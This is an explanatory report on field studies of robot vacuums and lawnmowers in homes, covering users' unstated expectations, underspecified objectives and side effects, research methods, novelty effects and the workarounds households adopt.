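# What field studies of robots in homes reveal about unstated user expectations

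## What a home robot is told and what its users leave unsaid

A home robot does household work, such as vacuuming a floor or mowing a lawn, without a person steering it. Its owner gives it a short instruction by pressing a button, tapping a phone app or speaking, and "vacuum the living room" is about as detailed as the instruction gets. The person giving it usually has other expectations that they don't state: the robot will leave the lamp cable alone, it won't damage the fringe of the rug or wake anybody, nobody will have to tidy up first, and it won't send pictures of the room anywhere.

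An unstated expectation is something a user wants or takes for granted about a robot's behaviour but has not told the robot. Much of the evidence about these expectations comes from field studies, in which researchers follow a robot in people's homes instead of a laboratory. In one, *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) gave Roomba robot vacuums to 30 households around Atlanta and visited them repeatedly over six months.

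Under that definition, an expectation is unstated if the user has not told the robot, even if they have clearly told someone else. One man in the Atlanta study told a researcher, before he had a robot, that he would rather not use one if he had to clear the wires off the floor for it. The Roomba had no way to receive that information. He gave up running it after a few tries because he had to pick up clutter each time.

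### What the instruction leaves open

A robot's objective is what it is built or told to achieve, including the limits it must respect. In a living room, the objective might be to pick up the dirt on the floor, stay off the stairs and return to the charger before the battery runs out. An instruction or objective is underspecified when it fits several behaviours that the user would not value equally. "Vacuum the living room" fits both a run that steers around the lamp cable and one that pulls the lamp off the table. A human cleaner would step over the cable without being told. In *Implicit Intelligence*, a test of AI agents on simulated phone tasks, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) argue that in ordinary speech, speakers always rely on shared context and expect the listener to supply what they leave unsaid.

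The gap is easiest to see in a reward function, which is an objective written as a formula that scores outcomes, so that a machine can choose the highest-scoring action. Take an invented one for the living room,

$$R = d - 0.1\,t,$$

where $d$ is the dirt collected in grams and $t$ is the length of the run in minutes. A run that collects 20 grams in 30 minutes and brings down the lamp scores 17. A run that collects the same 20 grams but spends two extra minutes going around the cable scores 16.8. The machine picks the run that breaks the lamp. It has nothing against lamps; the formula just gives them no weight, so any saving at all, however tiny, is worth one lamp. (A simple robot vacuum carries no such formula. Its objective sits in rules that engineers wrote, such as "after a bump, turn and carry on", and those can leave out the lamp just as completely.)

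The broken lamp is a side effect, a change the robot causes that its objective does not mention. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. Subtracting points for breaking the vase would still leave the electrical sockets and the walls unprotected. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds scratched furniture and bumped people, and the list could go on indefinitely. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Nobody has a complete list of those constraints for a living room, and a large part of the reason to study homes is to find out what would be on it.

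Researchers disagree about whether a side effect means the objective was wrong. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as one way of getting the objective wrong. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) holds that they can also happen when the objective matches what the user wants, because the robot's knowledge of the world is incomplete. The paper mentions a robot vacuum in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. That incident seems to fit the second view better than the vase example does. Spreading filth over a floor is a failure even at the literal job of cleaning it, and a longer list of prohibitions would not have helped a robot that can't recognise what it has just driven into.

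All of these machines are, at least loosely, embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world through a robot body. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) defines embodied AI more plainly for non-specialists as "AI that can do something physical", and Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, contrast it with "virtual" AI, which has no such body. Early robot vacuums have very little AI, but they belong here because people expect the same things of them as of the other machines and have lived with them the longest.

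### Unsaid, undiscovered and out of reach

A robot can disappoint its user in three ways that look much the same from across the room.

Users sometimes know exactly what they want from a robot but don't say it. In the Atlanta homes, parents put their own feet under the Roomba to test whether it was safe around children, and the owner of a chemically treated concrete floor watched for scratches from the brush. They checked for themselves because they had nobody to ask.

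Users sometimes discover a wish only when the robot violates it. One Roomba in the study broke a full-sized mirror. Sung and colleagues don't record whether anyone in that household had thought about the mirror beforehand, but a family asked to list what they wanted from the robot probably wouldn't mention leaving the mirror intact. *How to delight your customers*, an article on the Kano model of customer satisfaction, calls qualities that customers treat as basic "must-be requirements". Customers are extremely dissatisfied when one is missing, but meeting it only prevents dissatisfaction. If that is right, owners have no reason to notice such a wish while the robot respects it.

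Software designers have long dealt with customers who leave their needs unsaid. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a discussion of how engineers find out what a system must do, distinguishes several reasons why a customer's knowledge never reaches the analyst. The customer may withhold it on purpose, not realise it is worth mentioning, try to explain it and fail, or not know that they have it. A good interviewer may be able to draw out a wish that someone merely neglected to mention, but asking is much less useful when the person doesn't know the wish is there.

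Sometimes the user states a wish that the robot cannot carry out, however it is worded. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuums, mops and lawnmowers. One couple had hoped their vacuum would clean under the couch, but it didn't fit. Another owner's robot could get into the bathroom but not out again, so the owner shut the bathroom door before each run. This is a workaround, which means anything people do to make a robot usable that its instructions did not ask of them.

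Only the unsaid wish and the undiscovered wish are failures of specification. A rough test is to imagine that somebody had written the full wish into the objective before the run. If the robot would then have behaved acceptably, the specification was at fault. If it would have failed anyway, the robot needs better wheels or sensors, and a more careful account of what people want will not help. The technical papers draw similar distinctions. Amodei and colleagues separate a wrong objective from a right one that the system has learned to pursue badly, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* excludes system failure from its scope.

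Some complaints are harder to classify, including those about cables. Roombas in the Atlanta study dragged wires around, and telling them not to would have achieved nothing because robots of that generation had no sensor that could tell a wire from bare floor before driving onto it. The man who refused to clear his wires therefore had an expectation that was both unstated and impossible for the robot to meet. If the robot had a camera that could recognise cables, the same accident would be a failure of specification. Progress on this has been uneven. The Danish households all had at least one model from 2017 or later, yet in one of them some cables and a bag under a desk still caused a breakdown, meaning a run that stops or goes wrong so that a person must step in. Anyone looking for user expectations in old field studies has to ask what each robot was capable of doing.

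### Six kinds of expectation

The following working classification names the kinds of things people leave unsaid. It was made for this report and does not come from the literature.

- Expectations about the result concern the floor after the run: how clean it is, and how much of it. When Sung and colleagues asked people to mark on a plan of their home where the robot would run, every household marked the entire indoor area.
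- Expectations about what must not be harmed cover the cable, the rug and the mirror, along with pets and toes.
- Expectations about timing and presence concern when the robot runs and who is around. "Don't wake anybody" is one.
- Expectations about the effort asked of people cover preparation work (what people must do before each run, such as clearing the floor) as well as rescuing the robot and emptying it.
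- Expectations about information concern what the robot records and who gets to see it.
- Expectations about who decides concern whether the robot may start by itself, which rooms it may enter unasked, and whose word counts when two people in the house disagree.

One bad run can violate most of these expectations. A robot that jams on a cable at two in the morning leaves the floor dirty, damages the cable, and wakes someone who has to kneel down to free the robot.

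Sirdeshmukh and Wetter sort unstated requirements into four categories that only partly overlap with the six. Their "catastrophic risk", which concerns irreversible actions that no reasonable person would intend, falls under harm, and their "privacy and security" falls under information. Their "implicit reasoning" broadly covers goals that the context reveals. In one example, a phone should go silent during a medical appointment but still let emergency contacts through, which is an expectation about timing and presence. "Accessibility" cuts across the six. In Atlanta, people with physical disabilities hoped the robot would free them from relying on others to clean the floor, so a robot that needs the floor cleared first defeats that purpose. The phone scheme has no category for effort, presumably because an agent on a phone doesn't need physical help from its users.

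### How a robot vacuum finds its way, and what its settings can express

Early robot vacuums drove forward until their bumpers touched something, then turned and set off in a new direction. Sensors on the underside stopped them at the edge of a stair. They kept no record of where they had been. Given enough time, they crossed most of the floor they could reach, some of it many times. Because they could not tell one room from another, a user who wanted only the living room cleaned had to close the door. Sung and colleagues note that the Roombas in their study could not map the house, and that households took to running them in one room at a time.

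Later models use a spinning laser or a camera to measure the distance to walls and furniture. The robot builds a floor plan from these measurements while working out its own position on it. It can then cover the floor in rows, go back to a patch it missed, and find the charger. The plan also appears in a phone app, where the user can name rooms and draw on them.

Two models from the field studies fairly represent what users can tell such a robot. In *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, Vrain, Bieser and Wilson lent ten UK households the Deebot N10, a mid-range vacuum and mop with mapping, zoned cleaning and an optional schedule. Schneiders and colleagues lent three of their Danish households a Roborock S6 MaxV, which has schedules, no-go zones, virtual walls, voice control through Google Assistant or Alexa, and remote driving with a live camera picture. Users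 can also start either robot without giving it any instructions, and it will follow its defaults, which are what it does unless told otherwise. These features compare with the six kinds of expectation as follows.

| Expectation about | Closest setting | What the setting misses |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Cleaning zones | Whether the floor is clean afterwards |
| What must not be harmed | No-go zones, virtual walls | Anything that moves after the user draws the line |
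| Timing and presence | Schedule | Who is asleep or at home at that hour |
| Effort asked of people | None listed for either robot | How much tidying a run demands |
| Information | None listed for either robot | Who may see what the camera sees |
| Who decides | Schedule or start button | Whose wish counts in a shared home |

A home robot's settings take places and times, but most of its users' expectations are about things and people. A no-go zone drawn to protect a lamp cable stays where it is when the lamp is moved. A schedule for ten in the morning is meant to run the robot when nobody is asleep, but it fails when someone comes home from a night shift. A rule against sending pictures out of the house doesn't match what users expect either, because an owner who looks around the living room from work is receiving such a picture. The expectation must have been about who receives the pictures.

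These limits apply even to users who set everything up carefully, and users rarely change the settings. Spoken instructions may ease the limits. *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, lists natural-language control and "scene understanding" for avoiding obstacles among the ways AI is changing these products. A robot that understands sentences could in principle accept "mind the cable", but somebody still has to think of saying it. This is one reason engineers also work on formal methods for learning objectives from what people do.

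### How common these robots are

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 13% of US adults had a robot vacuum with AI features in February 2026. The question described a vacuum that uses AI to clean on its own, for instance by mapping a room and recognising objects in its path, so some owners of older models that navigate by bouncing off obstacles may have answered no. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners*, a survey of 1,070 adults, put ownership of any robot vacuum at 15% in May 2025. The two figures are roughly consistent and don't show a decline, because the surveys asked different questions and the smaller one has a margin of error of about two points.

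Figures from Europe are in the same range. Schneiders and colleagues cite 11% of Danish households in 2020, and European Cleaning Journal's *Household robots are booming* (2025) reports an estimate by the insurer Aviva that one in ten UK households owns a cleaning robot. IDC counted 32.72 million home cleaning robots shipped worldwide in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. Nearly three-quarters of them, roughly 24 million, were vacuums. IDC's count of robot lawnmowers that need no boundary wire was about two million.

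## Recording expectations before the robot arrives and use months later

People who have lived with a robot vacuum for six months can't reliably report what they expected of it at the start. They know what it can do, and they may have forgotten that they hoped for more. Researchers therefore have to record expectations before the robot arrives, then return several times to see whether and how they change. Sung and colleagues did this in Atlanta in 2007 and 2008, and a Swiss team did the same in 2011 on nearly the same schedule.

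### Five visits over six months

Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) describe the Atlanta procedure in *Robots in the Wild*. They first visited each home about a week before the robot arrived. Residents described in their own words what a robot is, rated how well they knew 14 famous robots shown in pictures, and made a collage of their ideal home robot from magazine cuttings. These exercises brought out things that a direct question might have missed. One participant's ideal robot was a guard, because she was a young single woman in an unsafe neighbourhood. The researchers then asked who cleaned, how often and with what. Finally, each household drew a plan of its home, coloured in the areas where it meant to run the robot, and showed the researchers around them.

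A week later the researchers brought the Roomba. They wanted everyone at home, children and pets included, because earlier work suggested that how a robot enters a household affects its later use. Residents looked over the box as they might in a shop, rated their expectations on seven-point scales, and unpacked the machine without advice. After a first run of 5 to 15 minutes, they filled in the scales again.

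Three more visits followed, about two weeks, two months and six months after the robot arrived. Each time, the residents coloured the plan again to show where the robot had actually been, repeated the ratings, and marked on a checklist what they had done with it. For *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013), Fink, Bauwens and colleagues made the same five visits to nine households around Lausanne and added a cleaning diary.

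There are much easier ways to collect opinions about a home robot. In *Astro, I'm Home!*, Fischer (2026) put a robot called Astro in a home for two months to find its usability problems, filmed those problems, and showed a video of under three minutes to people recruited online. Their reactions can reveal what puts people off a robot at first sight, but not what they would discover after several weeks with it in their own homes.

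### What an interview misses

People find it hard to describe their own routines. By the two-month visit, the Atlanta participants had trouble saying how they used the robot, and one said she kept track of it about as much as she did her refrigerator. Others felt guilty. One household had run the robot only a couple of times in two months, and when the researchers asked why, the residents said they should have used it more.

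Comparing two coloured floor plans avoids the problem of memory, because nobody has to recall what they expected. The plans also cover rooms that visitors never see. One household kept the researchers out of its upstairs bedrooms and offices, where it ran the robot most. The Swiss team also asked residents to draw on their plans the route they thought the robot would take. Fink (2014), in *Dynamics of Human-Robot Interaction in Domestic Environments*, a doctoral thesis on the same nine homes, reprints four of these drawings. One couple expected the robot to finish each room before starting the next and to stay longer around the table. Another household expected it to follow the walls and turn at right angles. The Roomba did neither and moved more or less at random. Few people would think to mention the order in which a machine should cover a floor, but the mismatch mattered later, when residents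 watched the robot leave a spot half done.

Diaries record small, dull events, along with the date, room, duration and person responsible, but it is hard to get people to keep them. In Atlanta the researchers planned to rely on disposable cameras and scrapbooks, but after four households only one person had recorded anything, in a diary of their own. The team then asked participants to email them about anything unusual, and seven did. The Swiss households did keep paper diaries, perhaps because the researchers there asked for them only for limited periods, such as the ten days before a visit. However, keeping a diary about cleaning may make people clean more. Ordinary vacuuming made up 17% of the logged tasks before the robot arrived and 8% at six months, and Fink and colleagues suspect the study prompted some extra vacuuming at the start.

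Repeated ratings show how opinions change, provided everyone understands the question the same way. The Swiss team had to discard all its ratings of emotional attachment because its two interviewers had explained the term differently. Family members also rated the robot in front of one another, which may have made their answers more similar.

A checklist lets people admit that they don't do something by leaving a box empty. The Atlanta list had 11 activities, including watching the robot for fun, naming it and cleaning with it. One household ticked ten of them at two weeks and none at six months, not even cleaning. At the last visit, the researchers also asked when the robot made a sound. Regular users could describe the start, stop and low-battery signals, while some other residents didn't know that it made any. This seems a better way to find out who uses a machine than asking people whether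 they use it.

The researchers noticed that participants focused on the robot's good points, possibly because they associated the visiting researchers with the product. To draw out complaints, they gave participants a cartoon of two people talking and asked them to fill the empty speech bubbles with the robot's pros and cons. Participants shared more of their bad experiences this way.

The Atlanta team decided against modifying the Roombas to log their own runs, though such a log would be the obvious instrument today. Participants told the team that they would have found it invasive. When one woman's robot broke down, the researchers asked her to try fixing it herself first, because they were curious about how people cope. She wrote back that they were cruel and had given everyone a robot "preprogrammed to fail". If they had altered the machines, they would have struggled to convince her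 otherwise. *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (2022), a study of older adults who hosted social robots for between one and twelve months, offers a reasonable compromise by combining usage logs with the participants' own accounts. Researchers still have to ask why a run ended after twelve minutes, even when a log shows that it did.

### Thirty households in Atlanta

The Atlanta households included 48 adults, none of whom had owned a robotic appliance before. The team made 149 of 150 planned visits because one household dropped out after the fourth. Sung and colleagues divide the six months into four stages of acceptance. People form expectations in pre-adoption, get a first impression in adoption, experiment and make changes in adaptation, and settle into a routine in use and retention.

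Before the robot came, people planned to vacuum every day instead of about once a week, with very little work of their own. Every household coloured in an indoor area, and one coloured in three whole floors, leaving out only the garage. Six participants who had never heard of robot vacuums based their expectations largely on films and fiction, and thought the robot might detect dirt from a distance. People also expected it to last, since some had kept an ordinary vacuum for over ten years.

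After a first run of a quarter of an hour, people generally liked the robot more but had learned little about whether it would do the job. The average overall impression rose from 4.58 to 5.00 out of 7, and perceived intelligence rose from 3.60 to 4.04. Usefulness for cleaning rose less, from 4.93 to 5.19, and that change could be chance.

The adaptation stage lasted about a month. People ran the robot more often than their floors needed, and tried it on a porch and inside a van. Accidents happened because the homes had not yet changed to suit the robot. Besides the broken mirror, robots swallowed toys and damaged furniture. Owners were fairly forgiving because they thought the robot was still learning its way around. But the Roomba had no map, so it learned nothing from hitting a mirror. The owners' patience depended on another unstated expectation, that the robot would do better next time.

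In practice, the owners learned to adjust their homes for the robot. Some adjustments were preparation, such as folding up rugs, picking up clutter, and blocking the robot's path with toy cars. Others were permanent, such as putting a book under a lamp so the robot would stop getting stuck on it, or even cutting the tassels off a rug. These lasting changes are adaptations in the narrow sense, which covers lasting changes to a home or its routines made to suit the robot. Sung and colleagues use the word for the whole stage.

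The rug's owner evidently cared more about having a robot that runs without getting stuck than about having tassels, once they couldn't have both. That doesn't mean they would have been happy for the robot to tear the tassels off by itself, and an engineer who wrote "this household does not mind damage to rugs" into the robot's objective would have misread them. They would probably have preferred a robot that could cope with tassels, but none was available.

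By six months, people were running the robot in fewer places. The household that had marked three floors now used it only in busy spots such as the living room and the kitchen. Sung and colleagues attribute this mainly to the robot's technical limits, such as the missing map. They don't count how many households made the change, and I hesitate to call all of it disappointment.

Colouring in a whole floor plan takes little effort, and people may not treat the home as a single unit when they clean by hand either. A Korean study that Sung and colleagues cite found that people cleaned in smaller units, down to particular spots in a room.

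People had also formed habits around the robot. They folded the rugs and put away the wires quickly before a run, and kept its cleaning brush next to their house keys so that they would remember the maintenance. Where to park the robot was harder to settle. They disliked having a vacuum cleaner on show, so some put it behind a couch or in an unused room, and then forgot about it. One household settled on a spot under a table by the front door, where visitors wouldn't notice the robot but the residents would see it on their way out. (It is easy to leave the look of an idle robot out of a specification, because its task has ended by then.)

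The first visit was most clearly useful in the case of the man who refused to clear wires for a robot, because the researchers had already recorded his reason when he stopped using it. The woman who accused the researchers of cruelty was enthusiastic about her robot. She named it Andreas, changed that to Ricky a day after it arrived, and sent the team news articles about robots. She was also satisfied with how it cleaned, but she too stopped using it, after five months of frequent technical failures.

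### Nine households around Lausanne

Fink and colleagues followed nine households with 30 people, half of them children, from March to October 2011. The diaries list 634 cleaning tasks, of which 193 involved the robot and 65 the ordinary vacuum cleaner. Like the Americans, the Swiss participants expected the robot to work equally well throughout the home. They also expected it to clean better and faster than their own vacuum cleaner, passing over each spot only once.

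In the diaries, the bathroom accounted for 35% of ordinary vacuuming but only 2% of robot runs, because participants were afraid that a wet patch would damage the robot. With at most 65 entries, 35% is no more than about 23 sessions, so one household with a strict bathroom routine could shift the figure considerably. The gap is probably real, though, since the participants gave the reason themselves. Their worry about water showed only in the runs they avoided, and an interviewer would have had to think to ask about those.

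A third of the 141 runs with a usable duration lasted 15 minutes or less. Fink and colleagues explain that people tended to stop the robot by hand instead of letting it finish. In the thesis, Fink puts the share of these short runs at 20%, but the table there counts runs of exactly 15 minutes in the next group up, which may explain the difference if people rounded their times. Many of the durations were estimates because owners who started the robot and went out didn't see it stop.

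People cut the runs short because they wanted a particular patch cleaned, such as the floor around the dining table, as quickly as they could have done it themselves. The robot would clean part of the patch and drive off. Most households took this for poor performance and gave up on the robot. Three tried other methods, such as moving the chairs away and leaving the robot there for half an hour instead of two minutes, which worked better. Two of the three went on to use it regularly.

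The Swiss participants changed their homes as well. A man living alone kept finding the robot stuck when he came back from work. He fixed one cause after another and had a "Roomba-safe" flat within a week, though he still lifted his coffee table onto the sofa before every run for six months. A 71-year-old woman cleared away newspapers she had kept in stacks for over two years, because she felt sorry for the robot as it bumped into them. One family bought covers for its television cables. The mother said the cables had annoyed her for a long time, which photographs of the living room alone would not have shown. The covers therefore reveal at least as much about that annoyance as about what she wanted from the robot.

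People revealed other expectations when they ruled out places and times for running the robot. The 71-year-old kept it in the kitchen because she feared it would mark her Persian carpets. Another woman tried it once in her painting room and felt it disturbed the mood. A couple wanted to run it downstairs at night, away from their small son, but it woke them up.

After six months, three households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally and two had stopped. The average rating for usefulness had fallen from 5.2 after the first run to 4.2, and the rating for its effect on the household from 4.2 to 2.8. People still found the robot easy to use, rating it 6.1 as before, but it changed less than they had hoped. The grouping is somewhat loose, because the 71-year-old counts as an occasional user although she stopped completely after about three months, and one family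 moved abroad before the last visit.

People who later rejected the robot had the highest overall expectations at the start, 5.7 out of 7, and those who later adopted it had the lowest, 4.5. Fink and colleagues suggest that the robot disappointed people who expected a lot and pleasantly surprised those who expected less. This is plausible, but the two households that rejected it contained only three adults. One was a father with a background in robotics, whose expectations Fink and colleagues describe as more realistic than the other participants', so disappointment is a poor explanation for his rejection. The other household had open rooms, no stairs and hardly any obstacles. The mother there vacuumed every day, and she disliked leaving the robot unsupervised and disliked its noise when she was home. By contrast, the man with the coffee table, whose small flat was full of awkward corners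 and who used to vacuum about once a month, ran the robot daily.

### Where the two studies disagree

Thirteen of the 30 Atlanta households named their robot within two weeks. One of the nine households in Switzerland did, calling it Elvis, apparently for fun. Sung and colleagues conclude that people began to see the robot as a social being, while Fink and colleagues conclude that people saw it as a tool, apart from children and the 71-year-old.

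The naming figures alone are not enough to settle this. Even if households in both places were equally inclined to name a robot, the Swiss group would have one name or none by chance about one time in twelve. The Atlanta checklist included naming, which may have given people the idea, and the team recruited partly through participants' friends, who compared experiences. The two groups also lived in different countries and had different Roomba models. The contrast also shrinks with time, as the number of Atlanta households that talked to their robot fell from 19 to 12 by the sixth month.

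Naming a robot is a doubtful measure of attachment. The 71-year-old never named hers, but she called the researchers before a holiday because she worried that it would lack attention. Attachment can hide users' expectations. Atlanta residents who still felt something for the robot tended to put more effort into maintaining it, and people who enjoy looking after a machine may not report the work as a burden.

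The teams also disagree about whether a robot gets more family members to clean. In Atlanta, children aged 9 to 12 became the main users in three households, and they also emptied the bin and changed the filters. In the Swiss diaries, women did 67% of the robot runs, and only about a tenth of all cleaning involved several people at once. Fink adds that children did 10% of the robot runs, compared with 21% of the ordinary vacuuming, and that all but two of the men had lost interest after about two months.

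Part of this is a difference in measurement, since Sung and colleagues asked whether somebody new had taken on the job, while the Swiss diaries recorded who did each task. Timing may explain more. The two Atlanta papers appear to number their households alike. If they do, one of the three homes where children were in charge is the one that ticked ten activities at two weeks and none at six months, and the children's new chore ended when the household stopped using the robot.

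### Free robots and willing households

Both teams gave the robots away, so no participant had decided that one was worth the money. In the Swiss study, none of the four occasional users would have bought the robot, yet all of them wanted to keep it. Asking only whether people wanted to keep their free robot would have shown far more acceptance than asking whether they would buy one.

Studying people who bought their robots solves that problem but creates others. In *Housewives or Technophiles?*, Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 Roomba owners. According to Fink and colleagues, most of these owners still did extra cleaning with an ordinary vacuum. But a survey of owners comes too late to record what they expected beforehand, and it is likely to miss people who got rid of the robot. Schneiders and colleagues partly covered both gaps by lending out robots as well as conducting interviews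 and home tours.

Everyone in the two Roomba studies had also volunteered. Fink and colleagues deliberately avoided households with no interest in a robot, and warn that their results don't generalise. In Atlanta, all but two of the 48 adults had a college degree, and 19 had a technical background or hobby. This bias should favour the robot, yet only three of the nine Swiss households adopted it. It also meant that neither team could record the expectations of people who would never let a robot into the house.

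iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, donated the Atlanta robots, and Fink and colleagues thank the company for its support, though the Swiss National Science Foundation funded their research. Neither paper reads like advertising, given the accidents, the failures and the number of people who gave up. The participants' good manners are a bigger worry. The Atlanta team asked at the end whether anyone had felt obliged to use the robot, and nobody said yes, but people who felt obliged to use it might also feel obliged to say that.

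The samples are also small. One cut rug proves that some owners will go that far, but 39 households are too few to establish how many would, and any percentage from nine homes needs a very wide confidence interval.

### How long a study has to run

The novelty effect is the extra interest and use that a new device gets in its first weeks. Fink's counts of robot runs per household per day in the Swiss diaries show how thoroughly this effect can hide how people use a robot later.

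| Group at the end of the study | Two weeks | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters (3 households) | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Occasional users (4 households) | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Rejecters (2 households) | 1.27 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The first column is the informative one. At two weeks, the people who later rejected the robot were running it more than once a day, slightly more often than those who became occasional users. A team that ended its study then would have reported nine satisfied households. The gap in the last column is expected, because Fink formed the groups partly from how much people were using the robot.

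Sung and colleagues recommend two months as the minimum, since they saw less change between two and six months than between two weeks and two months. The Swiss figures suggest that this is too short. Occasional users, the largest group, cut their use by two-thirds after the two-month visit. Important changes also came late in Atlanta. Technical problems became more common between two and six months, the woman with Ricky gave up in the fifth month, and another household started using its robot regularly only in the fifth month, after taking it to a cottage.

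Use of other kinds of home robot also declines early. According to earlier research summarised in *Robots in Family Routines* (2024), people generally use a robot less after a few weeks and often stop before six months. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), the logs of a fairly typical family show that use of jokes and dances fell faster than use of the activities the robot was there for. Such differences help sort expectations, because a feature that people still use after the fun has worn off is more likely to be one they wanted.

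Opinions can also recover. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, researchers placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and collected data six times. Ratings dropped at first and rose later. The Swiss vacuum ratings show no recovery, possibly because the robots were different. Still, researchers who make only one follow-up visit could easily catch people at the low point and mistake it for their settled view.

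A study described as "long-term" may not have recorded expectations before the robot arrived or use months later. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 studies and counted a study as long-term if the same users had more than three sessions across three consecutive days. That may be long enough for a classroom game, but it is too short to observe maintenance such as replacing a home robot's filter.

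Six months is therefore a sensible minimum for studying a robot that people are supposed to live with. Researchers would visit before the robot arrives, at first use, and at about two weeks, two months and six months. Robots that receive software updates may need another visit after a major one. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) cites research that found novelty effects also appear when a technology changes. If the budget allows only two visits, the best times are probably before the robot arrives and at six months. Researchers would then miss most of the accidents and first repairs in between, because by the sixth month people fold up the rug without thinking about it and may no longer mention it as something they do for the robot.

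## Finding expectations in changed homes and added chores

Workarounds are good evidence of unstated expectations because a researcher visiting a home can see them without relying on anyone's memory or readiness to complain. A folded rug, for example, is visible even if the people living there no longer notice that they fold it up for the robot. But people also move rugs, clip up cables and clear floors for reasons unrelated to the robot.

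### From a raised couch to an expectation

One Danish owner in the study by Schneiders and colleagues bought new legs for a couch so that the robot vacuum could get under it. To work out what this owner expected, a researcher can ask what the owner changed, which failure the change prevents, what the owner evidently wanted, and what else could explain the change.

The owner put taller legs on the couch. With the old ones, the robot would have left a patch of floor uncleaned. The owner evidently wanted the whole floor clean, including the part nobody sees, without having to move furniture or get out another vacuum. People also buy couch legs for their looks, but this owner said that the couch had to clear a "magical 10cm threshold", which strongly suggests that the new legs were meant to let the robot fit underneath.

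Most workarounds come without an explanation like that, but their timing can suggest the reason for them. A change made a day or two after a breakdown is probably related to it. The reason can also become clear when somebody forgets the workaround. When one Danish owner didn't clear the lawn before a run, the robot mower shredded a towel and then stopped until somebody freed it. Clearing the lawn had therefore been preventing both damaged belongings and interrupted runs.

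Some Danish households fixed their cables up off the floor. They may have wanted only to stop the robot jamming, or they may have cared about the lamp at the other end. An engineer has to know which, because the two concerns call for different robots. A stronger robot that drags the cable along and carries on would satisfy owners who minded only the jamming, but for owners who cared about the lamp, it would be much worse than the one they have. The cable clip looks the same in both cases, so the quickest way to find out is to ask the owner whether they would mind the robot pulling on cables if it never got stuck.

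The money and effort people put into a workaround give a rough minimum for how much they value its result. The couch's owner must have valued a clean floor underneath it at least as much as the money and trouble the workaround took, assuming they judged both correctly. As with the Atlanta owner who cut the tassels off a rug, the change doesn't show that they were glad to make it, and a robot that learned only from the altered room would misunderstand what they wanted.

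### The first homes to change

In an early study, *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (2006), Forlizzi and DiSalvo studied Roombas in homes over four months. According to a summary by Schneiders and colleagues, the pair found that people had to adapt the home before the robot could do its job effectively, and that how the robot entered a household affected who felt responsible for it.

A year later, Forlizzi (2007), in *How robotic products become social products*, added a comparison that later studies mostly lack. She gave six families in Pennsylvania either a Roomba or a light stick vacuum that cleaned about as well, and kept in touch with them for a year. According to *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, which funded the research, the stick vacuum changed nobody's routine, but the Roomba changed who cleaned, when they did it,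 and how people kept their floors. Some families decided that a machine that could clean under the furniture was worth the extra effort of keeping the floor clear.

The families with a stick vacuum didn't tidy more, which helps rule out the possibility that the Roomba families did so only because they had a new vacuum or expected a researcher to visit. The comparison can't separate the robot's usefulness from its charm, because a stick vacuum isn't much fun. Only three families had a Roomba, but two of them had got rid of their ordinary vacuum by the end, which suggests more than a passing interest.

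A family in an older house with many fringed rugs concluded that "this robot was not designed for this kind of house". They had apparently assumed that a household appliance would work in their home. Forlizzi's participants also wished for a closet with an outlet, where the robot could charge out of sight. Such a wish is a workaround that nobody has built yet, and this one is easier to interpret than most because people had no other obvious use for an outlet in a closet.

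### One chore becomes three

Schneiders and colleagues interviewed 12 of their Danish households remotely, toured nine more, and lent robots to the last three for ten days each. Participants contributed more than 220 pictures. The 21 households that already owned robots had all bought them to get rid of a tedious chore.

Before the robot came, the families thought of vacuuming or mowing as one job. Afterwards they had three: setting up the robot and its surroundings; preparing for each run and maintaining the machine; and the run itself. The robot could do only the last of these. Preparation usually meant clearing the whole floor, although some families learned never to leave anything on it.

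Owners also cleaned more often with the robot, because starting it took almost no effort. Some households went from vacuuming weekly to vacuuming daily, and some from mopping once a month to mopping several times a week. Preparation and maintenance increased as a result. Most owners knew before buying that they would have to do some setup, but some were surprised by how often the other tasks recurred. They had expected to put in effort once, and became aware of this expectation only when the work continued.

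All 13 households with a robot lawnmower altered their gardens. Some sank the trampoline into the ground. Others removed flower beds, laid tiles so that the mower could avoid a narrow passage where it got stuck, or put up fences to keep it from driving into a lake. Indoors, at least five households removed door sills. One owner replaced the grass in front of the house with stones and the grass at the side with tiles to avoid ever needing the manual mower again. The same owner had bought the robot vacuum only to reduce the work, so one person can expect different things of two robots.

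The following table applies the four questions to six of these changes. Schneiders and colleagues report the reasons for the changes involving the legs, sills, speaker feet and grass. The reasons for those involving the cables and trampoline are inferences, as is everything in the last column.

| What people changed | Failure it prevents | What they evidently wanted | What else might explain it |
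|---|---|---|---|
| Put the couch on taller legs | Robot can't get underneath | Hidden floor cleaned too | A taste for taller furniture |
| Removed door sills | Robot can't get into or out of a room | Every room cleaned without carrying the robot | Renovation already under way |
| Made new feet for the speakers | Robot scratches the speakers | Belongings left unmarked | Pleasure in making things |
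| Fixed cables off the floor | Robot jams on a cable or pulls it | A full run, an unbroken lamp, or both | Dislike of trailing cables |
| Sank the trampoline | Mower can't get past the frame | Lawn cut without moving the trampoline | Looks, or the children's safety |
| Replaced grass with stone and tiles | Mower can't reach every patch | No mowing by hand at all | A wish for less garden |

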